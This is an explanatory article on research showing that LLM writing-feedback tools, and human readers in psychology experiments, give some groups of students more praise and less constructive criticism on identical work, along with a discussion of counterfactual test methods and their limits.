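# How AI Writing Feedback Differs by Students' Race, Gender, Motivation and Disability, and the Research on Human Feedback Bias It Echoes

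## What automated writing feedback is, and what it means to praise more and criticise less

Automated writing feedback is commentary that a computer program produces on a piece of writing, for a teacher to pass on or for the student to read directly. The newest tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to respond to written instructions, called prompts. School districts across the United States are trying out several such tools, including Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a Stanford University study, found that four LLMs commented differently on the same essays when the prompt described the student differently, and that several groups received more praise and less constructive criticism. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in human readers since 1998.

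Suppose an eighth-grader writes in a letter to the school principal, "Students should have to do community service because it helps everybody." One reader comments in the margin, "I love how much you care about your community!" Another writes, "'Everybody' is too broad to convince the principal. Name one group that student volunteers have helped, and explain what changed for them."

The remark about caring is praise, and it leaves the student with nothing to do. The remark about "everybody" is constructive criticism: it names a weakness and helps the writer to mend it. Neither is biased on its own, since a good teacher might write either or both. Bias is a matter of comparison between groups of students, and it can take two forms:

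- **Positive feedback bias** means giving more favourable comments to members of one group than to others for work of equal quality.
- **Feedback withholding bias** means giving members of one group less criticism than others receive for work with the same faults.

More praise and less criticism often occur together, but either can occur without the other. In the following invented example, four groups of students hand in equally good essays with the same faults. The table gives the average number of comments per essay.

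| Group | Praising comments | Critical comments | Bias, compared with group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | (comparison group) |
| B | 5 | 4 | Positive feedback bias only |
| C | 2 | 1 | Feedback withholding bias only |
| D | 5 | 1 | Both |

Students in group B get the same corrections as group A, though the extra praise may leave them with too high an opinion of the essay. Students in group C get no more praise than anyone else, but they miss three chances to improve. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases if they measure only the overall tone of the feedback or the share of comments that are critical. For example, criticism makes up 67% of the comments for group A and 44% for group B, although both groups receive four critical comments.

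### Comments, grades and kinds of criticism

Many automated writing feedback systems give both scores and comments. Utah Compose, for example, scored students' writing from one to five on traits such as organisation and word choice, and also commented on it. ASCD's *How Effective Is AI in Giving Writing Feedback?* (2025), a research summary for teachers, quotes one of the system's compliments, "Your word choices make your narrative strong", and one of its suggestions, "Try adding strong verbs, specific nouns, adjectives and adverbs".

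A reader might give two students the same mark but write one of them a list of suggestions and the other a friendly line. A study of marks alone would miss this difference. A reader might also mark one group more generously but write the same remarks to everyone. Evidence that a system grades fairly therefore does not show whether its comments are fair.

Criticism can also be higher-order, dealing with argument, evidence and structure, or surface-level, dealing with spelling, grammar and form. The advice to name a group that volunteers have helped is a higher-order comment, and a note that "community" has two m's is a surface comment. If one student receives four spelling corrections and another receives four questions about evidence, the count of critical comments is the same for both, even though only the second has learned how to make the case more convincing. Later studies disagree partly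 because one team counts criticisms, another rates how favourable they sound, and another looks at their subject.

### Why criticism matters for learning to write

John Hattie and Helen Timperley's review *The Power of Feedback* (2007), one of the most cited works in the field, defines feedback as information that helps a learner close the gap between current performance and a goal. On this view, praising the student as a person does little for learning because it contains little information about the task. A comment on a weakness gives the student that information, provided they can understand it and act on it.

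Research suggests that automated feedback helps students, but by varying amounts. ASCD summarises a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) by Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues, which covered 20 studies and about 2,800 high school and college students. Automated feedback had a medium-sized positive effect on students' revisions or later writing, and a larger one for multilingual learners. The effects varied widely, and the researchers advised schools to combine automated feedback with support from teachers. The Utah system, which commented on the work of more than 130,000 students, had smaller effects. Students gained about 9 points on a 900-point state test in the first year, 4 in the second and 1 in the third. The gains may have shrunk because students used the system less as they moved into high school. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports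 that AI feedback can improve some outcomes, including aspects of literacy, but that the effects depend on pupils' age and subject.

These studies measured the combined effect of praise, pointers and scores. They support the view that informative comments help students write better, but they cannot show how much a student loses when a reader leaves out one criticism. More criticism is also not always better. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which students became discouraged when comments implied that the teacher did not trust them to improve.

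### How a language model produces comments

A feedback tool first assembles a prompt. In the basic version of the prompt, the Stanford researchers told the model to act as a middle school English teacher, gave it the assignment and the student's essay, and asked for comments that would "best address the student's needs" in revising. They also required each item of feedback to contain an excerpt from the essay and a comment on it.

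The model receives all of this as one long text, which software divides into tokens (words or parts of words). The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. An LLM used this way has no separate component that lists the essay's faults and then decides which to mention. Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before the reply, but they generate it token by token too.

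This explains how a fact about the student can change a comment about the essay. Suppose the model has written "Your argument is", and the next word has a 20% chance of being "unclear" and a 5% chance of being "powerful" (all percentages here are invented). The model computes these chances from the preceding text, including the prompt, so adding a sentence about the student to the prompt might lower "unclear" to 12% and raise "powerful" to 10%, even if the essay stays the same. Each word then influences the ones after it, so a comment that starts with praise may continue that way.

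A label is a statement about the student in the prompt. Tan and colleagues added one label at a time to the end of the basic prompt, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class." Their baseline was the feedback a model produced when the prompt had no label.

Labels can also reach a model in ordinary use. Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, list the fields that teachers fill in to use MagicSchool's Writing Feedback tool. Teachers must enter a description of the assignment, the grade level and the student's work. One optional field is for a rubric or the type of feedback, and another is for additional instructions. None of the fields is specifically for race, gender or disability, but a teacher who types "this student has a learning disability" into the instructions field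 supplies a label. A tool that draws on a school's student records could supply one without the teacher typing anything.

Implied cues, such as a name, a type of school or the wording of the essay, may also suggest the writer's identity. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested both stated and implied cues for gender. In one experiment they stated the author's gender in the prompt, and in the other they swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" for "she".

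### How many teachers use AI for feedback

Most American teachers now use AI for some part of their work, but far fewer use it to respond to students' writing. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered 545 teachers from preschool to twelfth grade in April and May 2026, and found that 62% had used AI for their work. Of those users, 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all the teachers surveyed, while 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials.

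Gallup's figures for overall use are similar. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of educators in American schools used AI tools in the last school year. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reported that 60% of teachers used them the year before, and that 16% used AI to grade.

Other surveys report higher numbers, partly because their questions differ. Education Week (2025) reported a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, in which 45% named grading tools among their uses of AI. Grading tools may well include software that marks multiple-choice quizzes, which has little to do with comments on essays. In the European Union, 31% of teachers who use AI generate text for student feedback or messages to parents, and 26% use it to assess or mark work (Euronews, 2025). In the OECD's 2024 international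 teacher survey, about a third of teachers used AI and a quarter of these used it to assess or mark work, which is roughly 8% of all teachers. The OECD expects that use has grown since.

Educators who rely heavily on AI devote a larger share of that use to feedback. Martinez Claeys and colleagues studied about 87,000 American educators, the most active 5% of MagicSchool's users between May 2023 and November 2025. Writing Feedback was their third most used tool and accounted for around 10% of the conversations that middle and high school teachers started on the platform.

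Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58% of American public school teachers had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback in early 2026. Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers tend to forward AI comments to students with minimal changes. When they do, any slant in the model's comments reaches the student largely intact.

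### The counterfactual test

None of these figures shows whether the comments are biased, and records of everyday use would not easily show it either. If a tool writes twice as many critical comments for students at one school as for those at another, it may be treating the two groups differently, or the first group's essays may have twice as many faults.

If groups of students receive different comments on different essays, the essays may be the cause. Comparing only essays with the same score reduces this problem but does not remove it, because two essays can earn the same score with different weaknesses. For example, one may have a strong argument but poor spelling, while the other has clean sentences but no evidence.

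A counterfactual test rules out this explanation. Researchers take one essay and change only the student's stated or implied identity. They might ask a model to comment on the letter about community service with the label "The student is female", and then on the identical letter with the label "The student is male". They count the critical comments in each reply, subtract one number from the other, and repeat this with several hundred essays. The average difference is an estimate of the label's effect. Faults in the essays cannot explain it, because every essay is tested with both labels.

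Chance can still make the feedback differ. The software draws tokens at random, so a model may write three criticisms of an essay on one run and five on the next from the same prompt. Du and colleagues measured this variation by sending 300 of their essays to the models a second time, unchanged. A difference between male and female versions counts as evidence of bias only if it is systematically larger than the variation between those replies.

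Swapping gendered words inside an essay is a slightly looser form of the test, because the two texts are no longer identical. A changed pronoun may alter what a sentence means or how natural it sounds, and the model may be reacting to that. Labels that state a student's characteristics avoid this problem, but they are more conspicuous than most of the information a model would receive in a classroom.

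In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of teachers who used AI for grading and feedback thought it improved the quality of that work. They may be right, but a teacher normally sees only one set of comments on each essay, not the comments it would have received if the student had been described differently. Each comment can look reasonable by itself even when one group consistently gets fewer suggestions than another.

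Feedback can differ between labels without being faulty. A student with a learning disability may benefit from shorter, plainer comments, and Tan and colleagues do not argue that feedback should ignore who the student is. The test shows that the label caused the change, but judging whether the change helps the student requires evidence about how students learn.

Psychologists used the same design with human readers long before LLMs existed. They gave people identical essays and varied only what those people believed about the author.

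## Laboratory experiments on how people comment on work by Black and minority writers

Kent Harber used this design in doctoral research at Stanford University to find out whether White people comment more leniently on Black students' writing. In *Feedback to Minorities* (Harber, 1998), White undergraduates read a flawed essay and commented on it for its author. Some believed the author was a Black fellow student, and others believed the author was White. According to *Social Psychology* (Myers, 2009), the researchers told the undergraduates that the project was about peer tutoring in a writing workshop, so they had reason to think a real student would read their comments.

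Participants were less critical when they thought they were writing to a Black student. Myers quotes one comment on the supposedly White student's essay: "I just want to lay my head down on the table and cry." Nobody wrote anything as harsh about the same essay when they thought its author was Black. Harber got the same results in a second study.

These results do not show whether the Black student received more praise, less criticism or both, because Harber subtracted the negative comments on content from the positive ones to get a single score. Croft (2011) points out this scoring method in *The Feedback Withholding Bias*, a master's thesis at the University of British Columbia.

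### Why content and mechanics differed

As Harber had predicted, participants were more lenient about the content of the Black student's essay, but not about mechanics such as spelling and grammar. A misspelling is wrong whoever wrote it, so a reader who corrects it is unlikely to be accused of prejudice. But judging an argument is more subjective, and a reader who calls it weak may worry that the criticism will seem prejudiced.

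Harber took the contrast as a sign that social motives influenced the comments. People were lenient only where criticism was open to dispute. If a stereotype had automatically changed how they read the essay, their comments on mechanics should have shifted too.

The contrast also fits what psychologists call "shifting standards", which means judging members of a stereotyped group against a lower bar, so that a mediocre essay seems good "for" someone from that group. Standards can shift easily for something as vague as a good argument, but hardly at all for the spelling of "necessary". In a passage Myers quotes, Harber suggests that well-meaning White students might hold negative stereotypes about Black students' verbal skills and so apply "less exacting standards". The difference between content and mechanics is therefore evidence against a bias that affects every kind of comment equally,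 but it doesn't show whether readers were worried or expected less of the writer.

In either case, a Black student with a reader like Harber's participants would still see the spelling mistakes marked but would lose higher-order criticism.

### Advice about a heavy course load

Crosby and Monin looked for a similar bias in academic advice. In *Failure to Warn* (2007), they asked peer advisers (students who help other students plan their studies) how they would respond to a student who proposed an overly demanding set of courses. The advisers said less about the plan's difficulty and pressed for fewer changes when the student was Black than when the student was White. Crosby and Monin then found the same pattern among students who were not advisers.

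Ratings differed by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). With a gap that size, the average person advising the White student gives a stronger warning than about 62% to 69% of the people advising the Black student.

Crosby and Monin's participants had no essay to judge, so a mistaken impression of someone's writing cannot explain their answers. But the student was hypothetical, and people may not say in a real meeting what they predict they would.

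### Measuring praise and criticism separately

Croft and Schmader (2012), in *The feedback withholding bias*, ran two experiments with undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to learn which part of the feedback changes. Croft's thesis describes both in detail. The experimenter told participants that the lab was setting up a mentoring programme with local schools and gave them several essays supposedly written by Grade 12 students. A profile sheet with each essay stated the student's ethnicity.

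Participants marked anything that needed improvement with a blue highlighter and anything particularly well written with a yellow one. They also rated each essay and gave it a score out of 100. To convince participants that the essay writers would receive this feedback, the experimenter asked them to sign a form agreeing to a video call and follow-up emails. Croft then measured the highlighting in centimetres.

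Study 1 had 52 White participants and compared an Aboriginal Canadian author with a White one. Study 2 had 62 participants (74% Asian, the rest White) and compared a Black author with a White one. These counts exclude 12 people who became suspicious about the purpose of the research. The table gives the averages.

| | White author | Minority author |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1 (Aboriginal author)** | | |
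| Criticism (cm of blue) | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Praise (cm of yellow) | 59.1 | 63.0 |
| Score out of 100 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| **Study 2 (Black author)** | | |
| Criticism (cm of blue) | 46.5 | 35.0 |
| Praise (cm of yellow) | 31.4 | 38.4 |
| Score out of 100 | 74.8 | 75.7 |

In Study 1, the two authors received similar amounts of criticism. In Study 2, participants highlighted 25% less of the Black author's essay as needing improvement, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, but gave the two authors almost the same score. A school that checked only scores for bias would have missed the difference in criticism.

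Croft concludes that the bias affected criticism but not praise. Study 2 supports the claim about criticism better than the claim about praise. Participants also highlighted 22% more praise for the Black author. This difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it, but an experiment with 62 people is too small to rule out an increase of that size.

Minority students received less criticism overall only in Study 2, where most participants were Asian, and neither study found a significant overall difference in grades. Some coverage overstated these results. Pacific Standard's *Are Evaluators Afraid To Criticize Minority Students?* reported that White undergraduates gave minority students fewer criticisms and higher grades.

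Croft suggests that the studies may have differed because Canadians discuss prejudice against Black people more often than prejudice against Aboriginal people, which may have made participants more careful about how they treated a Black author. But Croft also had participants in Study 2 read four essays instead of five, and told them to highlight only passages that were very good or badly in need of work. The results cannot show which change made the difference.

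The method has other limits. Each participant compared different essays by different authors, rather than the same essay with two different author descriptions. Croft rotated the profile sheets so that each essay was sometimes attributed to the White author and sometimes to the minority author, which should balance out differences in quality across the whole group. This mattered in Study 1, because participants thought an essay about Alcatraz was clearly better than the others, although nine students in a pilot test had rated the essays as equivalent. Highlighting is also a crude form of feedback, because a blue line shows the writer where a problem is but not what is wrong or how to fix it.

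### Who withheld criticism

Croft and Schmader also asked whether some people were more likely than others to hold back. They used two questionnaires that the psychologists Ashby Plant and Patricia Devine published in 1998. One measures internal motivation to avoid prejudice, which comes from a person's own values. The other measures external motivation, which comes from concern about what others will think.

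Each questionnaire has five statements, and people rate their agreement from 1 to 7. The statements can look very similar. One is about trying to act without prejudice "because it is personally important to me", and another is about doing so "in order to avoid disapproval from others". Someone can score high on both questionnaires, low on both, or high on only one.

The people who withheld the most criticism had low internal motivation and high external motivation. Among participants with low internal motivation, external motivation strongly predicted the gap between the two authors. For them, a rise of one standard deviation in external motivation went with a rise in withheld criticism of 0.6 standard deviations in Study 1 and almost one in Study 2. Among participants with high internal motivation, external motivation made almost no difference in either study.

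This pattern appeared in Study 1 even though participants showed no bias on average. Some held back criticism from the Aboriginal author, but others did not or were harsher, which offset the difference. The same combination of motives predicted higher ratings and grades for the minority author, but not more praise. Croft suspects that people who had held back criticism then raised their ratings to match.

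Croft's estimates for people with "low" internal motivation describe someone one standard deviation below the average, or about 4.5 on the seven-point scale. Such a person still leans slightly towards agreeing that avoiding prejudice is personally important, so the results do not describe committed racists who were hiding their views.

When Croft analysed the two authors separately in Study 2, participants with low internal and high external motivation rated the White author's ability lower than participants low on both did. So part of the gap between their ratings of the two authors came from what they thought, or said, about the White author.

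Croft and Schmader measured these motives but did not change them, so they cannot show that the motives caused the leniency. Participants also filled in the questionnaires after commenting on the essays, so going easy on a Black student might have affected their answers.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might be lenient, and the reasons lead to different predictions.

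| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Fear of appearing racist | People are more lenient if they worry about others' disapproval, and less lenient if nobody will know what they wrote |
| Protecting a self-image as fair | People are more lenient after something casts doubt on their fairness, and less lenient after reassurance, even in private |
| Appeasing an unfriendly recipient | People are more lenient towards anyone who seems cold or annoyed, whatever that person's race |
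| Sympathy | People are more lenient if they feel sorry for minority students |
| Lower expectations | People have a higher opinion of the same work when a minority student wrote it, whether or not they worry about prejudice |

Harber, Stafford and Kennedy (2010) ran the most direct test of self-image, with White trainee teachers. Before the teachers commented on a poorly written essay, the researchers boosted the trainees' image of themselves as egalitarian, threatened it with a loaded survey about social issues, or left it alone.

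Trainees who received the threat rated the content of the Black writer's essay more favourably and wrote kinder editing comments. They also recommended that the writer spend less time improving, and they used more softening phrases. Trainees who received the boost treated the Black writer just as other trainees treated the White writer. Neither the boost nor the threat changed the feedback to the White writer.

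The researchers decided who received the threat, so this experiment can show cause and effect, which Croft and Schmader's questionnaires cannot. It is also evidence against sympathy and lower expectations as complete explanations, because a survey about social issues should not make a trainee feel sorrier for a Black student or expect less of one, unless it reminded the trainee of racial inequality.

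The results do not clearly separate self-image from the fear of appearing racist, since people who have just begun to doubt their own fairness may also worry more about what others think. In an earlier experiment relevant to this question, *The positive feedback bias as a response to out-group unfriendliness* (Harber, 2004), 66 White women gave spoken feedback on a poor essay to a Black or White actor who posed as its author. The actor responded in a friendly or unfriendly way.

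The unfriendly Black actor received the highest proportion of positive comments. The unfriendly White actor did not receive a similarly high proportion, so a general wish to calm an annoyed person cannot explain the result. Sympathy is also unlikely to explain it, because people seldom feel more sympathy for someone rude than for someone pleasant. A cold response from a Black listener might instead make a White speaker wonder whether they had said something prejudiced.

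The women also rated the unfriendly Black actor most favourably after the conversation, when they had little reason to impress anyone. Harber concluded that they were protecting their self-image. Another possibility is that they wanted to be consistent, having just praised the essay to its author's face.

Croft and Schmader's findings point more towards the fear of appearing racist, since external motivation predicted withholding criticism. In other studies, results differ on which kind of motivation matters. Boykin and Smith (2019), in *Motivations to Control Prejudice Bias Performance Feedback in Developmental Relationships*, report that in Crosby and Monin's research, people with high internal motivation were less likely to warn the Black student.

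Boykin and Smith analysed 56 pairs of people, each with a White mentor and a Black or Latino mentee of the same sex. The pairs spent 45 minutes getting to know each other, then separated, and the mentors completed the motivation questionnaires. The mentee then gave a speech of at least five minutes about being qualified for a dream job, and the mentor gave spoken feedback. Independent judges watched the recordings, with one panel rating the speeches and another rating how positive the feedback was.

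For speeches of the same quality, mentors with higher internal motivation to avoid prejudice gave more positive feedback, and those with higher external motivation gave less positive feedback. The result for external motivation is the opposite of what Croft and Schmader's work would suggest. Boykin and Smith suggest that people who avoid prejudice only because of social pressure tire of the effort in a long face-to-face meeting. Someone highlighting an essay has more time to control what they do.

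However, every mentee in this study was Black or Latino. Without White mentees for comparison, the study can't show whether the mentors were responding to race. People who care strongly about fairness may be kinder to everyone.

Croft and Schmader measured sympathy with six statements such as "I feel sorry for minority students who struggle". Agreement did not predict withheld criticism in either study, and people who agreed more tended to withhold slightly less. This is evidence against a strong role for sympathy, at least the kind that people will admit to on a questionnaire, though sympathy may still play a small role.

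Lower expectations are harder to rule out as an explanation. Croft argues that if participants had really thought the Black author's essay was better, they would have rated it higher overall, and they did not. The link with external motivation also suggests that they were trying to manage how they came across. But participants believed that the authors would see both the ratings and the highlighting, so the ratings may not show what they privately thought. Croft proposed a better test, in which some participants would know that only the experimenter would see their ratings.

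Crosby and Monin's results are a more serious problem for this explanation. If advisers expected a Black student to struggle, they should have warned the student more strongly about a heavy course load, but their warnings were weaker. Lower expectations might still affect comments on essays by making mediocre work look like an achievement.

Unconscious prejudice may also help explain why people withhold criticism, but the evidence is weak. Croft and Schmader used an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair a group with good or bad words. In Study 2, participants who associated Black people more strongly with bad words withheld more criticism. In Study 1, a version of the test that measured associations between Aboriginal people and competence did not predict withholding.

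Wallace, Ruscher and colleagues (2010), in *Constructive feedback in cross-race interactions*, asked what might make people more candid. White college students emailed feedback to a high school student about a weak college admissions essay. The researchers told some of them that their comments would be compared with experts' comments, and others that they would be compared with novices'. In a second experiment, some participants also received a false test score suggesting that they were unusually free of prejudice.

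Croft reports that people gave the most helpful feedback when they expected to be compared with experts and had received the reassuring score. This suggests that they could see the essay's faults but were otherwise reluctant to mention them. Expecting the comparison may also have made them read more carefully, so reluctance may not fully explain the result.

Harber brought many of these ideas together in *The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback* (2023), a review of the research. According to the model, White people who give feedback to minority students often feel racial anxiety, a fear of revealing prejudice to others or to themselves, which they relieve by praising more and criticising less. Because this anxiety can come from either fear of appearing racist or protection of one's self-image, the model can explain the mixed results for internal and external motivation. It is also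 harder to disprove, since evidence of either motivation can support it.

### Replications and failed replications

In *The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (2019), Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues repeated Harber's basic experiment on a website, with Harber on the team. White undergraduates wrote at length about a poor essay supposedly by a Black or White fellow student. They gave the Black writer more praise and more encouragement to pursue a career involving writing, and rated the Black writer's essay, ability and prospects more highly. As in the 2010 experiment with trainee teachers, concerns about self-image led to kinder editing comments for the Black writer.

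The researchers also analysed the wording of the feedback. Comments to the Black writer used simpler and less analytic vocabulary, more personal pronouns and more positive emotion words, and their sentence structure was closer to that of the badly written essay. These comments were warmer but could come across as condescending. Participants who felt more uncomfortable about giving feedback used this lenient style more with the Black writer and made more substantial criticisms of the White writer's essay. As in Croft's second study, some of the gap may reflect tougher treatment of the White writer.

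A German attempt to reproduce Crosby and Monin's findings was less successful. Researchers asked 174 trainee teachers to advise a tenth-grader who wanted to take on an excessive timetable. Half saw the Turkish name Kerem, and half saw the German name Dominik. The trainees described the timetable as equally demanding to both students and did not urge either one significantly more strongly to change it.

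Participants suggested slightly smaller changes to Kerem and predicted that he would feel more positive emotions about school, but both differences could plausibly be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or more, and some of Crosby and Monin's effects were smaller. Germans may also worry less about appearing prejudiced against Turkish students than Americans do about appearing prejudiced against Black students. The study therefore weakens the case that people generally fail to warn minority students, but it does not show that the original American finding was wrong.

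Research on marking in British universities has also produced mixed results. Batey, in *Expectancies, Marking, and Feedback in Undergraduate Student Assessment*, found some evidence that markers wrote less useful in-text comments when an essay carried a name that was not White British. The summary comments showed less evidence of bias and sometimes contradicted the in-text comments. Less useful feedback could harm a student much as withheld criticism does, even without extra praise.

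Harber's review describes the positive bias as "reliable and enduring". It discusses the studies one by one without averaging their effects, and no meta-analysis of this research appears to exist. The review also focused mainly on peer-reviewed sources. If researchers who found no bias were less likely to publish, those sources would make the bias look more consistent than it is.

Many of the experiments were small. If Harber divided the 66 women in the 2004 study evenly, only 16 or 17 met each version of the actor. A comparison between two groups of that size reliably detects only very large differences, of about one standard deviation. Small studies can therefore miss real effects. If the drop in criticism in Croft's Study 2 was real and its size was estimated accurately, a study with 52 participants, like Study 1, would still miss an effect of that size more than 40% of the time.

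Harber took part in most of the experiments on essay comments, but the evidence does not depend on a single laboratory. Croft and Schmader, and Wallace and colleagues, found independent support using different measures. Crosby and Monin's work on advice is also independent. However, outside researchers have rarely repeated an experiment with a larger sample.

The participants and tasks also differ from those in a classroom. Harber's participants were college students in 1998 and 2004 and trainee teachers in 2010, according to Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* Most commented once on poor or mediocre work by a stranger, and knew little about that person except their race. A teacher knows a student for months, sees many pieces of work and may have to answer for the student's progress. That familiarity might reduce the bias, and so might accountability,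 if Wallace and colleagues are right. But a teacher also has to face the student the next day, which could make criticism harder to give. Harber and a new group of colleagues ran the experiment with working teachers in 2012.

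## Experiments with working teachers on race and migration background

In *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias*, Harber and colleagues (2012) tested whether teachers would show the same bias as undergraduates. White middle and high school teachers responded to a poorly written essay. Some believed its author was Black, others Latino, and the rest White.

According to the Rutgers University press release, *Are educators showing a 'positive bias' to minority students?* (2012), the 113 teachers worked in two public school districts in the New York, New Jersey and Connecticut area. One district was middle-class and White, and the other was more working-class and racially mixed. Harber's team had written the essay, but the teachers thought the student would receive their comments directly and the researchers would then see how much the advice helped.

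Teachers gave the Latino student more praise and less criticism than they gave the White student. Only teachers who lacked support from fellow teachers and school administrators did the same for the Black student. As in the experiments with undergraduates, the bias affected comments on the essay's content but not on its mechanics.

According to *Here's to a job well done or was it*, a commentary by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), an American policy group, the researchers suspected that teachers in a friendly school feel less stressed and more comfortable, and so are less likely to give a Black student undeserved praise. But if comfort at work makes White teachers more candid with Black students, it should also make them more candid with Latino students, and it did not.

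Chance may explain why the support teachers had at school seemed to matter for one student and not for another, because the groups were small. If the researchers divided the teachers evenly, only about 38 commented on each student's essay, and perhaps half of those had strong support.

The researchers also relied on what teachers said about support from their colleagues and administrators, rather than deciding who received it. Teachers who feel supported may also be more experienced or confident, or work in calmer schools, and any of these could make it easier to criticise a student's essay. The experiment therefore shows that the supposed author's race affected the comments, but not that a school could remove the bias by making its staff more supportive.

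Counting praise and criticism may also miss part of the difference. In a study by Reeves and colleagues, White undergraduates praised the Black writer more, but in simpler language that the researchers called "implicitly diminishing". If teachers do the same, two students could get the same number of compliments but form different ideas of what the teacher thinks they can do.

### Private judgements and feedback in Germany

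Research on German schools had mostly found the opposite bias. In one experiment, trainee teachers gave lower grades to essays by students with a Turkish background, even though they found the same number of errors in those essays as in others.

Nishen and Kessels (2022), in *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays*, suggested that the findings might conflict because participants were addressing different audiences. Participants gave their opinions to researchers in the experiments that found harsher treatment of minority students, and wrote to the student in those that found kinder treatment. A teacher might privately think less of a minority student's essay but soften the criticism when addressing that student.

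Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher privately scores two equally good essays, giving 5 out of 10 to a student with a German name and 4 to a student with a Turkish name. The teacher then writes comments that would suit a 6 for the first student and a 7 for the second. The feedback is inflated by one point for the first student and three points for the second. Nishen and Kessels predicted a pattern like this and designed an experiment to look for it.

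Their participants were 132 trainee teachers, so the results show how people respond to essays before they have much classroom experience. The researchers told one group that they were studying how trainees evaluate essays and that the students would never see the responses. They told the other group that they were running an online feedback project, and these trainees emailed each completed form to what they thought was the student's address.

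Each participant read three essays about digital media in schools. The first, a good essay under a German girl's name, was a warm-up and did not count towards the results. The other two were weak essays, one under a German boy's name and one under a Turkish boy's name. The researchers varied which name went with which essay, the order of the essays and the handwriting. Participants had to type the student's name at the top of the form, which made it hard to overlook. Coders who did not know the student's background then counted the participants' comments.

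The table gives the averages for each weak essay.

| | Judgement, German name | Judgement, Turkish name | Feedback, German name | Feedback, Turkish name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive comments | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Negative comments | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Negative comments on content | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Suggestions for improvement | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Tone, from 1 (cold) to 7 (warm) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
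| Grade, from 1 to 15 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

When trainees thought they were writing to a student rather than to researchers, they made 37% more positive comments and used a much warmer tone. The total number of negative comments did not fall significantly, so they softened the message mainly by adding praise. They also made many more suggestions, but this is weak evidence about their honesty, since researchers have no use for advice on rewriting a school essay.

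The gap between judgement and feedback was not larger for the student with the Turkish name. From judgement to feedback, positive comments rose by about 1.2 for both students, while the grade rose by 0.9 points for the student with the German name and 0.4 for the student with the Turkish name. Nishen and Kessels had expected the opposite pattern, but the difference in grades could be due to chance.

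The prediction failed because trainees in both groups favoured the Turkish student's essay. Over the whole experiment, the student with the Turkish name received 19% more positive comments than the student with the German name, higher ratings for content and a slightly better grade. Trainees also made 9% fewer criticisms of his content, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Comments on style and mechanics did not differ.

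These results are good evidence of a positive feedback bias but only weak evidence of a feedback withholding bias. Croft and Schmader had found nearly the reverse in their second Canadian study, where the drop in criticism was significant and the rise in praise was not. The German student with the Turkish name may have come away with too favourable a view of his essay, but he received about as many suggestions for improving it as his classmate did.

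Nishen and Kessels consider several reasons why the private judgements were not harsher. The trainees knew that researchers would read their answers, and typing a Turkish name may have reminded them of public debate about discrimination in schools. They may therefore have tried to seem fair to the researchers, or to themselves. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of public statement and never captured a private opinion. Each trainee also saw both names, which made it easier to guess what the study was about, although only four people questioned the cover story. (The researchers left them out of the analysis.)

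The trainees may also have shifted their standards, expecting less of the student with the Turkish name whether or not he would read their comments. But lower standards should also have raised their ratings of style and mechanics, which used the same loose scale as content, from "very bad" to "very good", and showed no bias. Nishen and Kessels add that researchers who found no bias against Turkish students may have had trouble publishing, which would make the earlier German evidence look more one-sided than it was.

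### Newer American experiments in mathematics

Recent American experiments have used mathematics, partly because it lets researchers separate the correctness of an answer from opinions about the student. Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian ran the largest, with 963 elementary and middle school teachers from across the country. The University of Southern California's school of education announced the results in October (Evaristo, 2026, *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations leads to...*).

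All the teachers commented on the same student work, but the researchers changed the photograph beside it to vary the student's race and gender. They randomly split the teachers into two groups, asking one to give specific feedback as usual and the other to also emphasise high standards and make clear that the student had the potential to meet them. Criticism given in this second way is called wise feedback, and carefully written messages of this kind have helped students in earlier experiments.

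The education blogger Pedro (2026), in *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?*, gives these figures for how often each type of remark appeared in the teachers' feedback.

| Remark | Usual instruction | High-expectations instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions both a strength and a weakness | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Praises the student's ability in maths | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Criticises the student's ability in maths | 0.5% | 2.7% |
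| Criticises the student's effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Evaristo describes the comments as more specific, and the first row supports this. Teachers with the extra instruction were also about half as likely to write feedback that mentioned neither a strength nor a weakness. They pointed out more weaknesses but did not offer more tailored suggestions for fixing them, and they were no better at analysing whether the solution was mathematically right.

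As an unwelcome side effect, the instruction led teachers to tell students more often that they were bad at maths or had not tried hard enough, which nobody had asked them to do. Teachers who received the instruction criticised the ability of both Black and White girls more often than teachers who did not. Criticism of effort rose significantly for every group except White boys.

These group differences are less certain than the overall changes. Even with the extra instruction, only about one piece of feedback in 36 criticised effort, so a few remarks could decide whether the rise for one group was statistically significant. A significant rise for Black boys and a non-significant one for White boys also would not prove that the instruction affected the two groups differently; the researchers would have to compare the two rises directly.

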